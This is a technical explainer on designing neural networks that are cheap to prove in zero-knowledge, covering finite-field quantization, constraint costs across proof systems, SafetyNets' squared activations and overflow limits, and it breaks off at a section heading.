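# Designing proof-friendly neural networks with polynomial activations and low-bit weights

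## What makes a neural network expensive to prove?

A cryptographic proof of inference is a piece of data showing that a particular neural network, run on a particular input, produced a particular output. The person checking it does not rerun the network and, in many designs, never sees the weights (the numbers learned in training). Research on such proofs is called zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the network, so some researchers change the network itself by replacing its activation functions with squaring, restricting its weights to a few values, or removing some of its nonlinear steps. Whether a change helps depends on how much computation each operation requires inside a proof.

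A hospital might pay a company for answers from a diagnostic model that an auditor has tested. The company runs the model on its own machines, and the hospital sees only the answers. The company could save money by serving a smaller model, and the hospital would struggle to notice. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case like this and explains that customers can't check the answers by rerunning the model because its weights are a trade secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions a subtler substitution, in which the provider rounds the model's numbers more coarsely than it admits.

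In the cryptographic solution, the company is the prover, which runs the network and makes the proof, and the hospital is the verifier, which checks it. The company first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that binds the company to those exact weights without revealing them. With every answer, it then sends a proof that the committed weights give that answer on the hospital's input. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, treat this as the standard pattern and add that the input can have its own commitment when it is the private part. If the auditor tested the weights behind the same commitment, the audit covers these answers too.

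Soundness means that a prover with a wrong answer has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017), an early system for proving neural networks, keeps that chance below 1 in 2³⁰, roughly one in a billion. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the hidden values beyond what the answer reveals. Some systems don't provide it. In SafetyNets, for example, both the prover and the verifier know the weights. Neither property guarantees that the model is accurate, so if the committed network misreads a scan, the company can still produce a valid proof that the network gave that output.

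On a 192-core machine, Sanjaya and colleagues needed 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens with a system called zkGPT, about 1,560 times the 94.55 milliseconds they needed to generate the response. Xia and colleagues trace such overheads to four causes. The prover works with numbers of 31 to 256 bits, while AI chips use 8 or 16. It must account for every intermediate value in the network. It must also commit to all of that data, which often exceeds the machine's memory. Much of this overhead comes from translating the network into the arithmetic that proof systems use.

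### From real numbers to a finite field

Most of these proofs do their arithmetic in a finite field, which consists of the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every sum and product replaced by its remainder after division by p. An arithmetic circuit is a computation written only as additions and multiplications of these numbers. The witness is the full set of values the prover fills in for the circuit, including every intermediate result and any helper values the proof needs. A constraint is an equation that the witness must satisfy.

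A network's weights are fractions, often negative, so they must be converted to field elements. This is usually done by multiplying each number by a power of two, rounding to an integer, and using the upper part of the field's range for negative numbers. *Bionetta* (Zakharov, Kurbatov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a proving framework of the same name, works through 0.2 × −0.3 with p = 9,967 and five fractional bits, a scale of 2⁵ = 32. Scaling turns 0.2 into 6.4, which rounds to 6, and −0.3 into −9.6, which rounds to −10 and is represented in the field as 9,957. The product 6 × 9,957 = 59,742 leaves remainder 9,907 when divided by p, which represents −60. Because both factors were scaled by 32, the product is scaled by 32² = 1,024, so the result is −60/1,024, or about −0.059, compared with the true answer of −0.06.

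The result has ten fractional bits instead of five. Further multiplications add more, and eventually the integer wraps around p and becomes meaningless. In another example from Zakharov and colleagues, numbers have 80 fractional bits, so a fifth power needs 400 bits, but the field they use has room for only 254. The network therefore has to rescale now and then, dividing by a power of two and rounding. A finite field has no rounding, and its division doesn't help here. For example, modulo 9,967, 7 divided by 2 is 4,987, because 2 × 4,987 leaves remainder 7.

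The prover therefore supplies the quotient and the remainder as helper values. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, v = qB + r, where B is the divisor and r lies between 0 and B − 1. To bring −60 back to five fractional bits, the prover divides by B = 32, which gives q = −2 and r = 4. The rescaled product is −2/32, or −0.0625.

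That equation alone doesn't guarantee a correct result. A dishonest prover could offer q = 100 and r = 6,707, which satisfy the equation because 100 × 32 + 6,707 = 9,907. The prover could then claim that 0.2 × −0.3 is 3.125. A range check prevents this by proving that a field element represents an integer within given limits, here 0 to 31 for r. The quotient needs a range check too, because r = 5 is within limits and q = 4,670 then satisfies the equation. These checks don't contribute to the network's output, and a plain run contains none of them, but a proof needs them in many places.

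### What each operation costs

How much an addition or a multiplication costs depends on the proof system. Three families matter for neural networks.

In a rank-1 constraint system, or R1CS, every constraint requires the product of two weighted sums of witness values to equal a third weighted sum. The coefficients in those sums are constants of the circuit. For example, y = x₁³ + x₂², from Zakharov and colleagues, needs three constraints: t₁ = x₁ · x₁, t₂ = t₁ · x₁, and y − t₂ = x₂ · x₂. The addition doesn't need its own constraint because it is part of a weighted sum in the third one. The same is true of any addition or multiplication by a known constant, while each product of two unknowns needs a constraint.

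Long sums inside constraints are not entirely free. Dellepere, Mishra and Shirzad (2024) explain in *GARUDA and PARI* that in Groth16, a widely used R1CS proof system with very small proofs, the cryptographic work grows with the number of constraints, not the number of terms inside them. The prover still has to compute the sums, but this ordinary field arithmetic takes little computation compared with the cryptographic operations. Groth16 also requires a separate setup for each circuit, so if the weights are constants of the circuit, retraining the network means a new setup.

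A neural network needs far fewer constraints when its weights are public. A linear layer multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. If the weights are public, the circuit can contain them as constants, and a sum over n inputs needs only one constraint, or none when it feeds straight into the next step. If the weights are hidden, they are unknowns in the witness. Zakharov and colleagues count n + 1 constraints for the same sum, one for each product and one for the total, and a witness of 3n + 3 values instead of n + 2. They compiled several networks both ways. A fully connected digit classifier with two million weights took 2.19 million constraints with the weights as unknowns and 0.25 million with the weights as constants. The difference is about one constraint per weight, as expected from the n extra constraints in each sum. For ResNet18, an image classifier that applies each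 weight at many positions in the image, the count fell from 37.85 million to 1.16 million.

This suits a phone that uses a public model to prove something about its owner's face, which is roughly what Bionetta is for. It does not help the company in the opening example, because that company wants to hide its weights and Bionetta does not support private weights.

Plonk-style systems, named after the proof system PLONK, lay the witness out in a table. A "gate" is a polynomial equation that must hold on every row where the circuit switches it on, and other rules force cells in different places to be equal. In this layout additions take up space. *R1CS vs Plonk*, a tutorial on the Bionetta approach, has a neat demonstration: the tutorial's linear regression with 100 constant weights compiles to 1 R1CS constraint and 100 Plonk constraints. Gates that take more inputs narrow the gap. Zhu (2025),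 in *Plonkify*, converted a circuit of 229,847 R1CS constraints into 855,296 basic Plonk constraints, or 429,166 with a richer set of gates. (A row in one format and a constraint in the other are different amounts of work, so these ratios are only a rough guide.)

Additions take more work to prove in these tables, but custom gates and lookups make awkward functions easier to prove. Xue and colleagues say this is why general-purpose zkML frameworks such as ezkl and zkml use the format. The trade-off may not be permanent. Dellepere and colleagues built Garuda, a system with both custom gates and free additions, and measured it at almost 5 times the speed of Groth16 and 2.67 times that of HyperPlonk, a fast Plonk-style system. However, they benchmarked it on a hash function, and Garuda, like Groth16, needs a setup for each circuit.

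The third family uses the sum-check protocol to avoid handling linear layers one constraint at a time. Sum-check is an interactive proof that a polynomial sums to a claimed value over all 0/1 inputs. It applies to matrix multiplication because each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. A sum of 2ᵐ terms takes m rounds. In each round, the prover sends a short polynomial, the verifier replies with a random number, and the remaining sum halves in size. The GKR method (after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum) applies sum-check to a circuit layer by layer, reducing a claim about the output to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input.

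For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, run on a batch of k examples, the computation takes n·m·k multiplications, while Ghodsi and colleagues calculate that the prover's sum-check in SafetyNets takes work proportional to only m·(n + k). Hiding the weights also takes less work with sum-check than in R1CS. At the end of the sum-check, the verifier needs the value of the weight matrix, viewed as a polynomial, at one random point. If the weights are public, the verifier computes that value itself. If they are hidden, the prover "opens" its commitment to the weights at that point, revealing the value with a proof that it matches the commitment.

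Sum-check protocols can prove squared activations with one more sum-check per layer, but they can't handle common activation functions such as ReLU, sigmoid and softmax as directly. SafetyNets excludes these three from every layer except the last, which the client can compute itself. The framework paper *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) lists two main ways to prove such functions in sum-check systems, bit decomposition and lookup tables, and both add helper values to the witness.

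| Operation | R1CS with Groth16 | Plonk-style | Sum-check / GKR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, or multiplication by a public constant | free | about one row per term | part of the layer's sum-check |
| Product of two unknowns, or a square | 1 constraint | 1 row | part of the layer's sum-check |
| Sum of n inputs times public weights | at most 1 constraint | about n rows | one sum-check for the whole matrix |
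| The same with hidden weights | n + 1 constraints | about 2n rows with basic gates | the same sum-check, plus opening the weight commitment |
| ReLU of a b-bit value | b + 1 constraints, fewer with lookups | lookups | helper values, checked by bits or lookups |

Counts like these predict proving time only loosely. When Xia and colleagues timed six provers, the sum-checks took 80–85% of the time in one GKR system running a single transformer block. In a system outside the sum-check family, commitments took the largest share, 56.3%. In zkLLM, a prover for large language models, computing the witness took 44% on a 2,048-token prompt. A change to a network that greatly speeds up one prover can therefore have little effect on another.

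### ReLU, bit by bit

ReLU returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. This takes very little computation on a normal processor, but it is harder to prove in a finite field, where numbers wrap around and no short polynomial can test whether a number is greater than zero. The prover has to establish the sign by splitting the number into smaller parts, such as bits.

In R1CS, proving the ReLU of a value x that fits in b bits, including the sign, takes b + 1 constraints, while squaring x takes one. For the ReLU, the prover adds 2ᵇ⁻¹ to x, which makes the result non-negative, and supplies the binary digits of that result. Each digit d must satisfy d(1 − d) = 0, which only 0 and 1 solve, so checking the digits takes b constraints. Checking that the digits, weighted by powers of two, sum to x + 2ᵇ⁻¹ is linear and needs no extra constraint. The top digit is 1 exactly when x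 is zero or more, so multiplying it by x gives the ReLU and takes one more constraint. With b = 8, the total is nine. The value 6 becomes 134, or 10000110 in binary, and its top digit is 1, so the output is 6. The value −10 becomes 118, or 01110110, and its top digit is 0, so the output is 0.

The cost of a ReLU depends heavily on the number of bits, b. Zakharov and colleagues split the whole field element, so their b is 254 and a ReLU costs 255 constraints. With 16-bit values it would cost 17. The shorter split requires a bound on x, which can come from an earlier check or from the split itself. As the tutorial site RareSkills explains, splitting a number into n bits also proves that it is below 2ⁿ, since a larger number can't be written in n bits. The designer has to be sure that the network keeps its values within the bound, or an honest prover will be unable to finish the proof.

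The full-width split needs an extra check that the b + 1 count leaves out. In the toy field with p = 9,967, numbers have 14 bits, which can express values up to 16,383. The value 6 then has two valid sets of digits, those of 6 and those of 9,973, because both numbers leave the same remainder when divided by p. Under Bionetta's sign rule, where a top digit of 1 means negative, the second set turns 6 into a negative number and its ReLU into 0. The extra check rules out the second set. The security firm zkSecurity explains that the standard comparison routine for R1CS circuits rejects widths above 252 bits because of the same ambiguity.

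That routine also doesn't check that the two numbers it compares fit the expected bit-width, because it splits only their difference into bits. The developers of Dark Forest, a space-conquest game that uses zero-knowledge proofs, overlooked this in an early version. According to Zokyo's *Dark Forest v0.3*, an attacker could pass the game's range test with very large numbers and so colonize planets far outside the playing field. Trail of Bits (2023) reports that the developers fixed this by requiring a proof that the coordinates fit in 31 bits.

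Comparing b + 1 constraints for a ReLU with one for a square overstates the square's advantage, because a ReLU in this form can include the rescaling. The circuit already has the digits, so it can drop the lowest ones and multiply the rest by the sign digit without adding constraints. A square doubles the number of fractional bits and produces no digits to drop, so any rescaling takes a separate step. Zakharov and colleagues rejected polynomial activations for this reason, arguing that in a moderately deep network the separate rescaling steps cancel out the saving in constraints. Their argument is good for R1CS with public weights, but weaker where the network is shallow enough, or the field large enough, to go without rescaling.

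A lookup argument replaces the digit checks with a table. The prover and verifier agree on a list of permitted values, or of permitted input–output pairs of some function, and the prover shows that every value it used is on the list. In the version that Bionetta adopts, the prover also states how many times it used each entry. The proof then compares two sums at a random number X. The first has a term 1/(X + z) for every value z that the prover used, and the second has a term m/(X + t) for every table entry t that it used m times. If some z is missing from the table, the sums almost certainly differ. The number of constraints grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table. A table of all 254-bit numbers would be far too large, so the prover cuts long numbers into chunks. With 8-bit chunks, the table has 256 entries and a full-width ReLU needs 32 lookups instead of 254 digit checks.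 For a layer of 100 ReLUs, this reduces the number of constraints from roughly 25,500 to about 3,700.

Lookups are the main reason that larger networks with ordinary activations can be proved. *Jolt Atlas* (2026), which presents a system built around lookups, states that without such techniques, functions like ReLU and softmax often dominate the proving work. Lookups still take time, accounting for 27–39% of the proving time in the proofs of fine-tuning steps that Xia and colleagues timed.

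Some of the work of proving a neural network comes from the compiler that writes its circuit. The compiler usually builds each operation from a template that includes every check the operation could need on its own, so two neighboring layers may both prove a bound on the same number. Xue and colleagues wrote a tool that removes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply it. When two checks are each redundant only because of the other, the tool has to keep at least one, since removing both would let a dishonest prover pass verification. On circuits from ezkl and zkml, the tool removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and 48.7% at most, and reduced proving time by a third on average, without changing the network or its accuracy. A comparison between a redesigned network and an ordinary one should start from circuits without these redundant checks. Otherwise, the redesign will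 get credit for savings that a better compiler would have achieved.

### What a designer can change

The remaining proving work depends on the network, and the designer can change four things about the network. The first is the activation. A square needs only one constraint and no digits or tables, but the rescaling must still be handled elsewhere. The second is the precision. Using fewer bits per number makes the splits shorter and the tables smaller, and allows more multiplications before the values outgrow the field. The third is the set of allowed weights. Multiplying by a weight of −1, 0 or 1 amounts to subtracting, skipping or adding, which could matter a lot when the weights are hidden and every product needs a constraint, but very little when they are public constants. Finally, the designer can reduce the number of nonlinear steps, which account for nearly all the constraints in an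 R1CS proof with public weights.

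## How is a network with squared activations proved, and how deep can it be?

SafetyNets (Ghodsi and colleagues, 2017) proves networks whose operations, apart from the last activation, are all matrix multiplications and squarings. The proof needs no binary digits, lookup tables or helper values, and is less than 8 kilobytes for a batch of 2,048 inputs. However, each squaring doubles the length of the numbers in the network, so after a few layers they are too large for the field.

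A very small network with input (1, 2) is enough to show the whole proof. The first layer has two neurons with weights (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the weighted sums are 3 and 5, and squaring gives 9 and 25. The output layer has one neuron with weights (1, 2), so the output is 1 × 9 + 2 × 25 = 59. The prover sends 59. The verifier knows the weights and the input, and wants to check the answer without computing the intermediate values 3, 5, 9 and 25.

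### Multilinear extensions

SafetyNets turns every list of values into a polynomial called its multilinear extension. The positions in a list of 2ᵐ values can be numbered with m binary digits. The multilinear extension is the only polynomial in m variables that has degree at most 1 in each variable and equals the right entry whenever the variables are set to the digits of a position. The two squares, 9 and 25, need just one variable, t. Their extension is Ỹ(t) = 9(1 − t) + 25t = 9 + 16t, which gives 9 at t = 0 and 25 at t = 1. It also has a value at every other field element, such as Ỹ(4) = 73, which no neuron produces.

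These extra points let the verifier check a whole list at a single point. If the prover changes the 25 to 26, the extension becomes 9 + 17t, which matches the correct one only at t = 0. In general, two different polynomials of total degree d agree on at most a fraction d/p of all points. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) uses this fact, called the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, throughout. The extension of a list of 2,048 values has total degree 11. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the smaller of the two primes in SafetyNets, a check at a random point misses a change in the list with probability at most 11/p, or about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁷.

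A matrix works the same way, with one group of variables for the row and another for the column. A layer's values on a batch of inputs also form a matrix, with one row per neuron and one column per input.

### From the output back to the input

The verifier starts at the output, where the prover claims that 1 × 9 + 2 × 25 = 59. The extension of the output weights is W̃(t) = 1 + t, so the claim is that W̃(t) · Ỹ(t) sums to 59 over t = 0 and t = 1. To prove this with sum-check, the prover sends the product as a polynomial, h(t) = (1 + t)(9 + 16t) = 9 + 25t + 16t². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 9 + 50 = 59, then picks a random field element, say 4, and computes h(4) = 365. The verifier knows the weights and computes W̃(4) = 5, so the claim about the output reduces to the claim that Ỹ, the extension of the squares, equals 365/5 = 73 at t = 4.

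In a larger layer the sum runs over more variables, and the prover and verifier repeat the step once for each. The general formula is

Z̃(q, r) = Σⱼ W̃(q, j) · Ỹ(j, r),

where Z̃ is the extension of the weighted sums, q and r are random points that stand in for the neuron and the input, and j runs over the neurons of the previous layer. With 2,048 of those, the sum-check takes 11 rounds. The formula comes from Thaler, who designed the protocol for matrix multiplication that SafetyNets uses. It lets the prover compute the product by any algorithm, whereas a general GKR proof would work through every multiplication in the circuit.

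Next comes the squaring. The verifier has to turn the claim Ỹ(4) = 73 into a claim about the sums 3 and 5, whose extension is Z̃(t) = 3 + 2t. It might seem enough to ask for Z̃(4) and square it, but Z̃(4) is 11, and 11² is 121. The square of 3 + 2t has degree 2, so it can't be the extension of the squares, which has degree 1. The two agree at t = 0 and t = 1 and nowhere else. Ghodsi and colleagues therefore write the extension of the squares as a sum over the 0/1 points, where squaring is correct:

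Ỹ(s, r) = Σⱼ,ₖ Ĩ(s, j) · Ĩ(r, k) · Z̃(j, k)².

Here j runs over the neurons and k over the inputs in the batch. Ĩ is the extension of the identity matrix. At 0/1 points, it is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. For single variables, Ĩ(s, t) = (1 − s)(1 − t) + st.

The small network has only one input, so the factor for the batch drops out. With s = 4, Ĩ(4, t) is −3 + 7t, and the sum is −3 × 9 + 4 × 25 = 73, as it should be. The prover sends

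h(t) = (−3 + 7t)(3 + 2t)² = −27 + 27t + 72t² + 28t³.

The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −27 + 100 = 73 and picks another random element, say 2, where h(2) = 539. It computes Ĩ(4, 2) = 11 itself, so Z̃(2)² must be 49, and the prover states that Z̃(2) is 7. (A prover who answered −7 would also pass this check, but would enter the next step with a false claim.)

The first layer is another matrix product. At the point 2, the extension of its weights is 1 + 2t, and the extension of the input is 1 + t. Their product, 1 + 3t + 2t², is 1 at t = 0 and 6 at t = 1, which sum to 7. The verifier picks t = 3, where the product is 28. This time it knows both factors, 7 and 4, so it can confirm the result without the prover and accepts the output of 59.

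If the prover had claimed 60, its first polynomial would have had to add up to 60, so it couldn't have been the true one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two points. Unless the verifier happens to pick one of those points, the prover must now defend a false claim about the layer below. The same argument applies at each layer until the verifier reaches the input and does the last calculation itself. Because the argument depends on the degree, the verifier must also reject any polynomial whose degree is higher than the formula allows.

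### What a higher degree adds

The degree of the activation determines how much the prover sends in each round. In the matrix product, t appears once in the extension of the weights and once in that of the values, so each round's polynomial has degree 2. In the squaring step, t appears once in Ĩ and twice in the squared term, so the degree is 3. In general, an activation of degree d gives a polynomial of degree d + 1, which the prover sends as d + 2 field elements, and the verifier replies with one more. A round therefore takes 4 elements for a matrix product, 5 for a square and d + 3 for an activation of degree d. The activation x² + x needs the same number of elements as x² because both have degree 2.

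For the largest network in the SafetyNets paper, on a batch of 2,048 inputs, the four matrix products take 44 rounds and the three squaring layers take 66. Together, these rounds use 506 field elements, or about 8 kilobytes with the larger prime, 2¹²⁷ − 1. Fourth-degree activations would raise the total to only 638 elements, though the prover would also have to evaluate the sum in each activation round at six points instead of four.

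The same formula shows why ReLU doesn't fit this method. A polynomial that equals ReLU on all 16-bit integers must be zero at 0 and at all 32,768 negative integers. A nonzero polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so the degree would have to be at least 32,769, and every round would take tens of thousands of field elements.

### What SafetyNets achieved

Ghodsi and colleagues tested networks on three tasks. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a harder version of it with random backgrounds, they used two convolutional layers, each with squared activations and pooling, and a fully connected output layer. For TIMIT, a speech recognition dataset, they used three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and an output layer of 183. They trained all the networks with floating-point numbers and converted them to integers afterwards.

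The SafetyNets abstract reports accuracies of 99.4% on MNIST and 75.22% on TIMIT. The main text gives an error of 25.7% for the integer version of the TIMIT network, equivalent to 74.3% accuracy. The networks did about as well as the same designs with ReLU. They also learned faster, but their gradients could become so large that Ghodsi and colleagues had to clip them. The abstract calls the results state of the art, but the paper cites lower errors from other work, of 0.45% on MNIST (compared with 0.63% for SafetyNets) and 18.5% on TIMIT (from a group of nine networks).

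Making the proof added about 5% to the prover's running time. The verifier checked it 8 to 82 times faster than it could run the network, depending on batch size. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 3b·N/p, where b is the number of inputs in the batch and N is the number of neurons in all layers, including the input. For the TIMIT network with 2,048 inputs and the smaller prime, this bound is about 1 in 47 billion, which is below the paper's guaranteed limit of 2⁻³⁰ (about 1 in 1.07 billion).

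The 5% overhead for SafetyNets can't be compared directly with the 1,560-fold overhead that Sanjaya and colleagues measured for zkGPT. The baseline for SafetyNets is a network that already runs in field arithmetic on an ordinary processor, which is much slower than low-precision inference on an AI chip. The prover also has nothing to commit to, because the verifier knows the weights and the squarings need no helper values. If the TIMIT network had to rescale after each squaring, the prover would have to commit to at least one helper value for each of the 12.3 million activations in the batch and prove that these values lie within the right limits. This would take far more work than the current proof, in which the prover sends 506 field elements.

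The restrictions are severe, however. A verifier who knows the weights could run the network itself, so the only benefit is speed. Even that requires large batches, because evaluating W̃ at a random point means reading every weight in the layer, which is about as much work as running the layer on one input. The network must also use sum pooling, which adds up neighboring values, because finding their maximum or dividing by their number isn't easy to write as an arithmetic circuit. None of the tested networks had more than four layers. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, one reviewer asked whether the results would hold for much deeper networks and for harder images such as those in CIFAR-10. Another placed the paper below the bar for acceptance, partly because it supports so few kinds of network.

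### How fast the numbers grow

Besides accuracy, the size of the field limits how deep a network with squares can be. Suppose all inputs and weights are below 2⁸ in magnitude and each neuron sums 256 products (a fan-in of 2⁸). In the first layer, each product is below 2¹⁶, each sum is below 2²⁴, and each square is below 2⁴⁸. In the second layer, the weights and the summing add another 16 bits, so sums are below 2⁶⁴ and squares are below 2¹²⁸. In the third layer, sums are below 2¹⁴⁴ and squares are below 2²⁸⁸, which can be too large for a 254-bit field.

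If the values entering a layer have *a* bits, the weights have *w* bits and the fan-in is 2ᶠ, the squares have up to 2(*a* + *w* + *f*) bits. For ternary weights (−1, 0 and 1), *w* = 0, because multiplying by them never makes a value larger. The table gives the resulting bounds for a fan-in of 256.

| Squarings | 8-bit inputs and weights | 8-bit inputs, ternary weights | Inputs and weights both −1, 0 or 1 |
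|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁴⁸ | 2³² | 2¹⁶ |
| 2 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁴⁸ |
| 3 | 2²⁸⁸ (overflows) | 2¹⁷⁶ | 2¹¹² |
| 4 | 2⁶⁰⁸ (overflows) | 2³⁶⁸ (overflows) | 2²⁴⁰ |
| 5 | 2¹²⁴⁸ (overflows) | 2⁷⁵² (overflows) | 2⁴⁹⁶ (overflows) |

Ternary weights allow one more squaring than 8-bit weights, and ternary inputs allow another. Lower precision can't take a network much further than this, because the number of bits at least doubles with every squaring, however few there are at the start. For the same reason, a larger field adds few squarings. Ten squarings with 8-bit inputs and weights would require a field of about 41,000 bits. Activations of higher degree exceed the field's size after fewer layers. With fourth powers, values in the 8-bit network reach 2⁹⁶ after one layer and 2⁴⁴⁸ after two.

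These are worst-case bounds, and real networks stay well below them because positive and negative products partly cancel and few weights are as large as the limit allows. The TIMIT network could therefore have three squarings in a 127-bit field, where the bounds for 8-bit numbers would permit only one. Ghodsi and colleagues chose the precision so that the largest value computed on their validation data would fit in the field.

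This method works for a client whose inputs resemble the validation data, but it guarantees nothing about other inputs. If a value wraps around the field, the output is meaningless, but the verifier still accepts the proof because the prover computed that output correctly. An attacker could search for an input that causes this. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a prover for large language models, takes the stricter approach of deriving a limit for every intermediate value and showing that none of them can wrap.

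### Precision against depth

Ghodsi and colleagues use one scaling factor for the inputs and another for the weights. Larger factors reduce rounding errors but produce larger numbers. The field with p = 2⁶¹ − 1 can represent values from about −1.15 × 10¹⁸ to 1.15 × 10¹⁸. The following excerpt from the paper's table shows the validation error and the largest value for each pair of factors, for a network with two squarings on the digits with random backgrounds.

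| | Weights × 4 | Weights × 8 | Weights × 16 | Weights × 32 | Weights × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs × 4 | 18.8%, 4.0 × 10⁸ | 7.3%, 4.0 × 10¹⁰ | 4.2%, 5.5 × 10¹² | 3.9%, 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 4.0%, 8.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Inputs × 16 | 18.8%, 9.4 × 10¹⁰ | 7.2%, 1.1 × 10¹³ | 3.6%, 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 3.7%, 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | too large, 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Inputs × 64 | 18.5%, 2.5 × 10¹³ | 7.3%, 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3.8%, 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | too large, 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | too large, 5.6 × 10²¹ |

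Doubling the scale of the inputs multiplies the largest value by about 16, and doubling the scale of the weights multiplies it by roughly 128. Both numbers follow from the design of the network. After two squarings, the output is a fourth-degree polynomial in the inputs, so doubling them multiplies it by 2⁴. The weights of the first layer go through both squarings and contribute four factors of 2, those of the second layer contribute two, and those of the output layer one, which makes 2⁷. (The original table labels the two factors the other way round, but these growth rates show which is which.)

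Accuracy depends most on the precision of the weights. The error falls from about 19% to below 4% as the weight factor rises from 4 to 16, and then stops falling. Ghodsi and colleagues chose 16 for both factors and measured a test error of 4.67%. The largest value was then 1.3 × 10¹⁵, well within the field's range. The field would have been too small for a third squaring, because the two factors of 16 alone account for 92 bits of the output in a network with three squarings, up from 44 bits with two.

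The documentation of the *Circom Circuits Library for Machine Learning*, a set of ready-made R1CS circuits, shows the same effect in decimal with an MNIST network that has one convolutional layer, the activation x² + x and an output layer. The inputs and weights all have a scale of 10⁹, so the first layer's sums have a scale of 10¹⁸, their squares 10³⁶ and the outputs 10⁴⁵. The circuit computes the activation as x² + 10¹⁸·x so that both terms have a scale of 10³⁶.

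A 254-bit field can hold numbers of up to about 76 decimal digits. The documentation, which is marked as outdated, therefore recommends scaling factors of at most 10^(76/ℓ) for a network with ℓ layers. *Bionetta* reports the same limit for *keras2circom*, a tool that converts Keras machine learning models into R1CS circuits. With 30 layers, the largest factor is about 340, which leaves two or three decimal digits of precision, and *Bionetta* concludes that the tool can't handle deep networks.

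The rule allows scaling factors that are too large for networks with squared activations. It assumes one factor per layer, which is right when layers only multiply by weights, but each squaring doubles the number of factors accumulated so far. A network with four squarings and five layers of weights has nine layers, so the rule allows factors of 10⁸. But its outputs contain 47 factors, 16 from the inputs and 31 from the weights. For their product to stay below 10⁷⁶, each factor can be at most about 41.

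### Does rescaling cancel the saving?

A deeper network with squared activations has to rescale in separate steps, so *Bionetta* prefers ReLU, which includes the rescaling. *Bionetta* says a separate rescaling takes roughly d constraints for an activation of degree d, but this looks like a slip. By its own count for splitting a number into bits, the rescaling should take about b constraints, where b is the number's bit length.

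We can test the argument on the earlier 8-bit network, in R1CS with public weights, where linear layers add no constraints. With ReLU, each sum has 25 bits including the sign, so a ReLU that also brings the value back to 8 bits takes 26 constraints. With squares, if the circuit cuts a value to 8 bits just before squaring it, the square has 16 bits and the next sum has 33 including the sign. Cutting and squaring that sum takes 34 constraints. The circuit could also let the numbers grow over two or three layers before cutting them. The table compares these options, both for splits that match the length of the number and for splits of all 254 bits, which *Bionetta* uses.

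| Constraints per neuron and layer | Splits match the number's length | Splits cover all 254 bits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 26 | 255 |
| Square, rescaled in every layer | 34 | 255 |
| Square, rescaled in every second layer | 41.5 | 128 |
| Square, rescaled in every third layer | 60 | 86 |
| Square, never rescaled | 1 | 1 |

If the splits match the length of the numbers, the objection holds and is stronger than *Bionetta* suggests. Rescaling less often adds constraints, because each squaring doubles the length of the numbers and the eventual split has to cover all of those bits. A circuit could match ReLU's 26 constraints by cutting the sums to 4 bits before squaring them, but it would lose precision without using fewer constraints than ReLU.

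Full-width splits give the opposite result. Each split takes 254 constraints however short the number is, so a network that needs a split in only every third layer uses about two thirds fewer constraints. By its own count, *Bionetta* would therefore need fewer constraints with squares, as long as the precision is low enough for the field to hold several squarings in a row. Its developers could reduce the count even more by keeping ReLU and shortening the splits, which would bring it from 255 to 26. Their lookup tables reduce the constraints for every split, but a longer number still needs more lookups.

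The objection doesn't apply to shallow networks. Without any rescaling, a 254-bit field has room for two squarings and an output layer with 8-bit weights, or three squarings and an output layer with ternary weights. Each activation then takes one constraint instead of 26, which is a large saving for a small classifier if the weights are public. If the weights are hidden, every neuron in this example needs another 256 constraints to multiply its inputs by its weights. Replacing ReLU with squares then reduces the total per neuron from 282 to 257, or about 9%, even without rescaling.

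In a sum-check system such as SafetyNets, the first rescaling makes more difference than any later one because the prover needs no helper values until then. Rescaling even once requires helper values and a way to commit to them and check that they are within their limits, which SafetyNets doesn't have.

Systems built around lookup tables already have all of this. In Sable, Solberg rounds the values at fixed points in every layer, checks the rounding with lookups, and uses tables for the nonlinear functions too. Sable proved all 64 layers of the language model Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, so depth is no obstacle for such a system. *Bionetta*'s objection mostly doesn't apply here, because a network with ReLU would need the same rounding as a network with squares. But squares would also help little, since they would save roughly one lookup per value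 and leave the rounding unchanged.

Networks that never rescale also overflow sooner in newer proof systems. Xia and colleagues distinguish provers based on elliptic curves, whose fields have about 256 bits, from recent ones, whose fields have 31 to 64 bits and multiply much faster. In a 64-bit field, the 8-bit network has room for one squaring, but the sums of the next layer can overflow. Sable's 31-bit field can hold a sum of 256 products (up to 2²⁴) but not always its square (up to 2⁴⁸), so the network would have to rescale before its first activation.

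## Which polynomial activations can be trained, and what accuracy do they lose?

SafetyNets was about as accurate with x² activations as with ReLU, but it had at most four layers, and its images were handwritten digits. On small color photographs, networks with x² are several percentage points less accurate than the same designs with ReLU. The activation x² + x takes no more work to prove and recovers much of the lost accuracy. Deeper networks often fail to train because polynomials grow very fast outside a narrow range of inputs. With the right precautions, image classifiers made only of additions and multiplications now come within a percentage point of the accuracy of comparable ordinary networks. There is less evidence for language models.

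A designer can replace each activation in a trained network with a polynomial that approximates it, or put the polynomials in before training so that the weights adapt to them. Chielle, Alam and colleagues (2025) explain in *PAPER*, which covers image classifiers for encrypted data, that training with the polynomials in place allows much lower degrees. An earlier system that replaced ReLU after training used polynomials of degrees 15, 15 and 27.

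### Swapping ReLU after training

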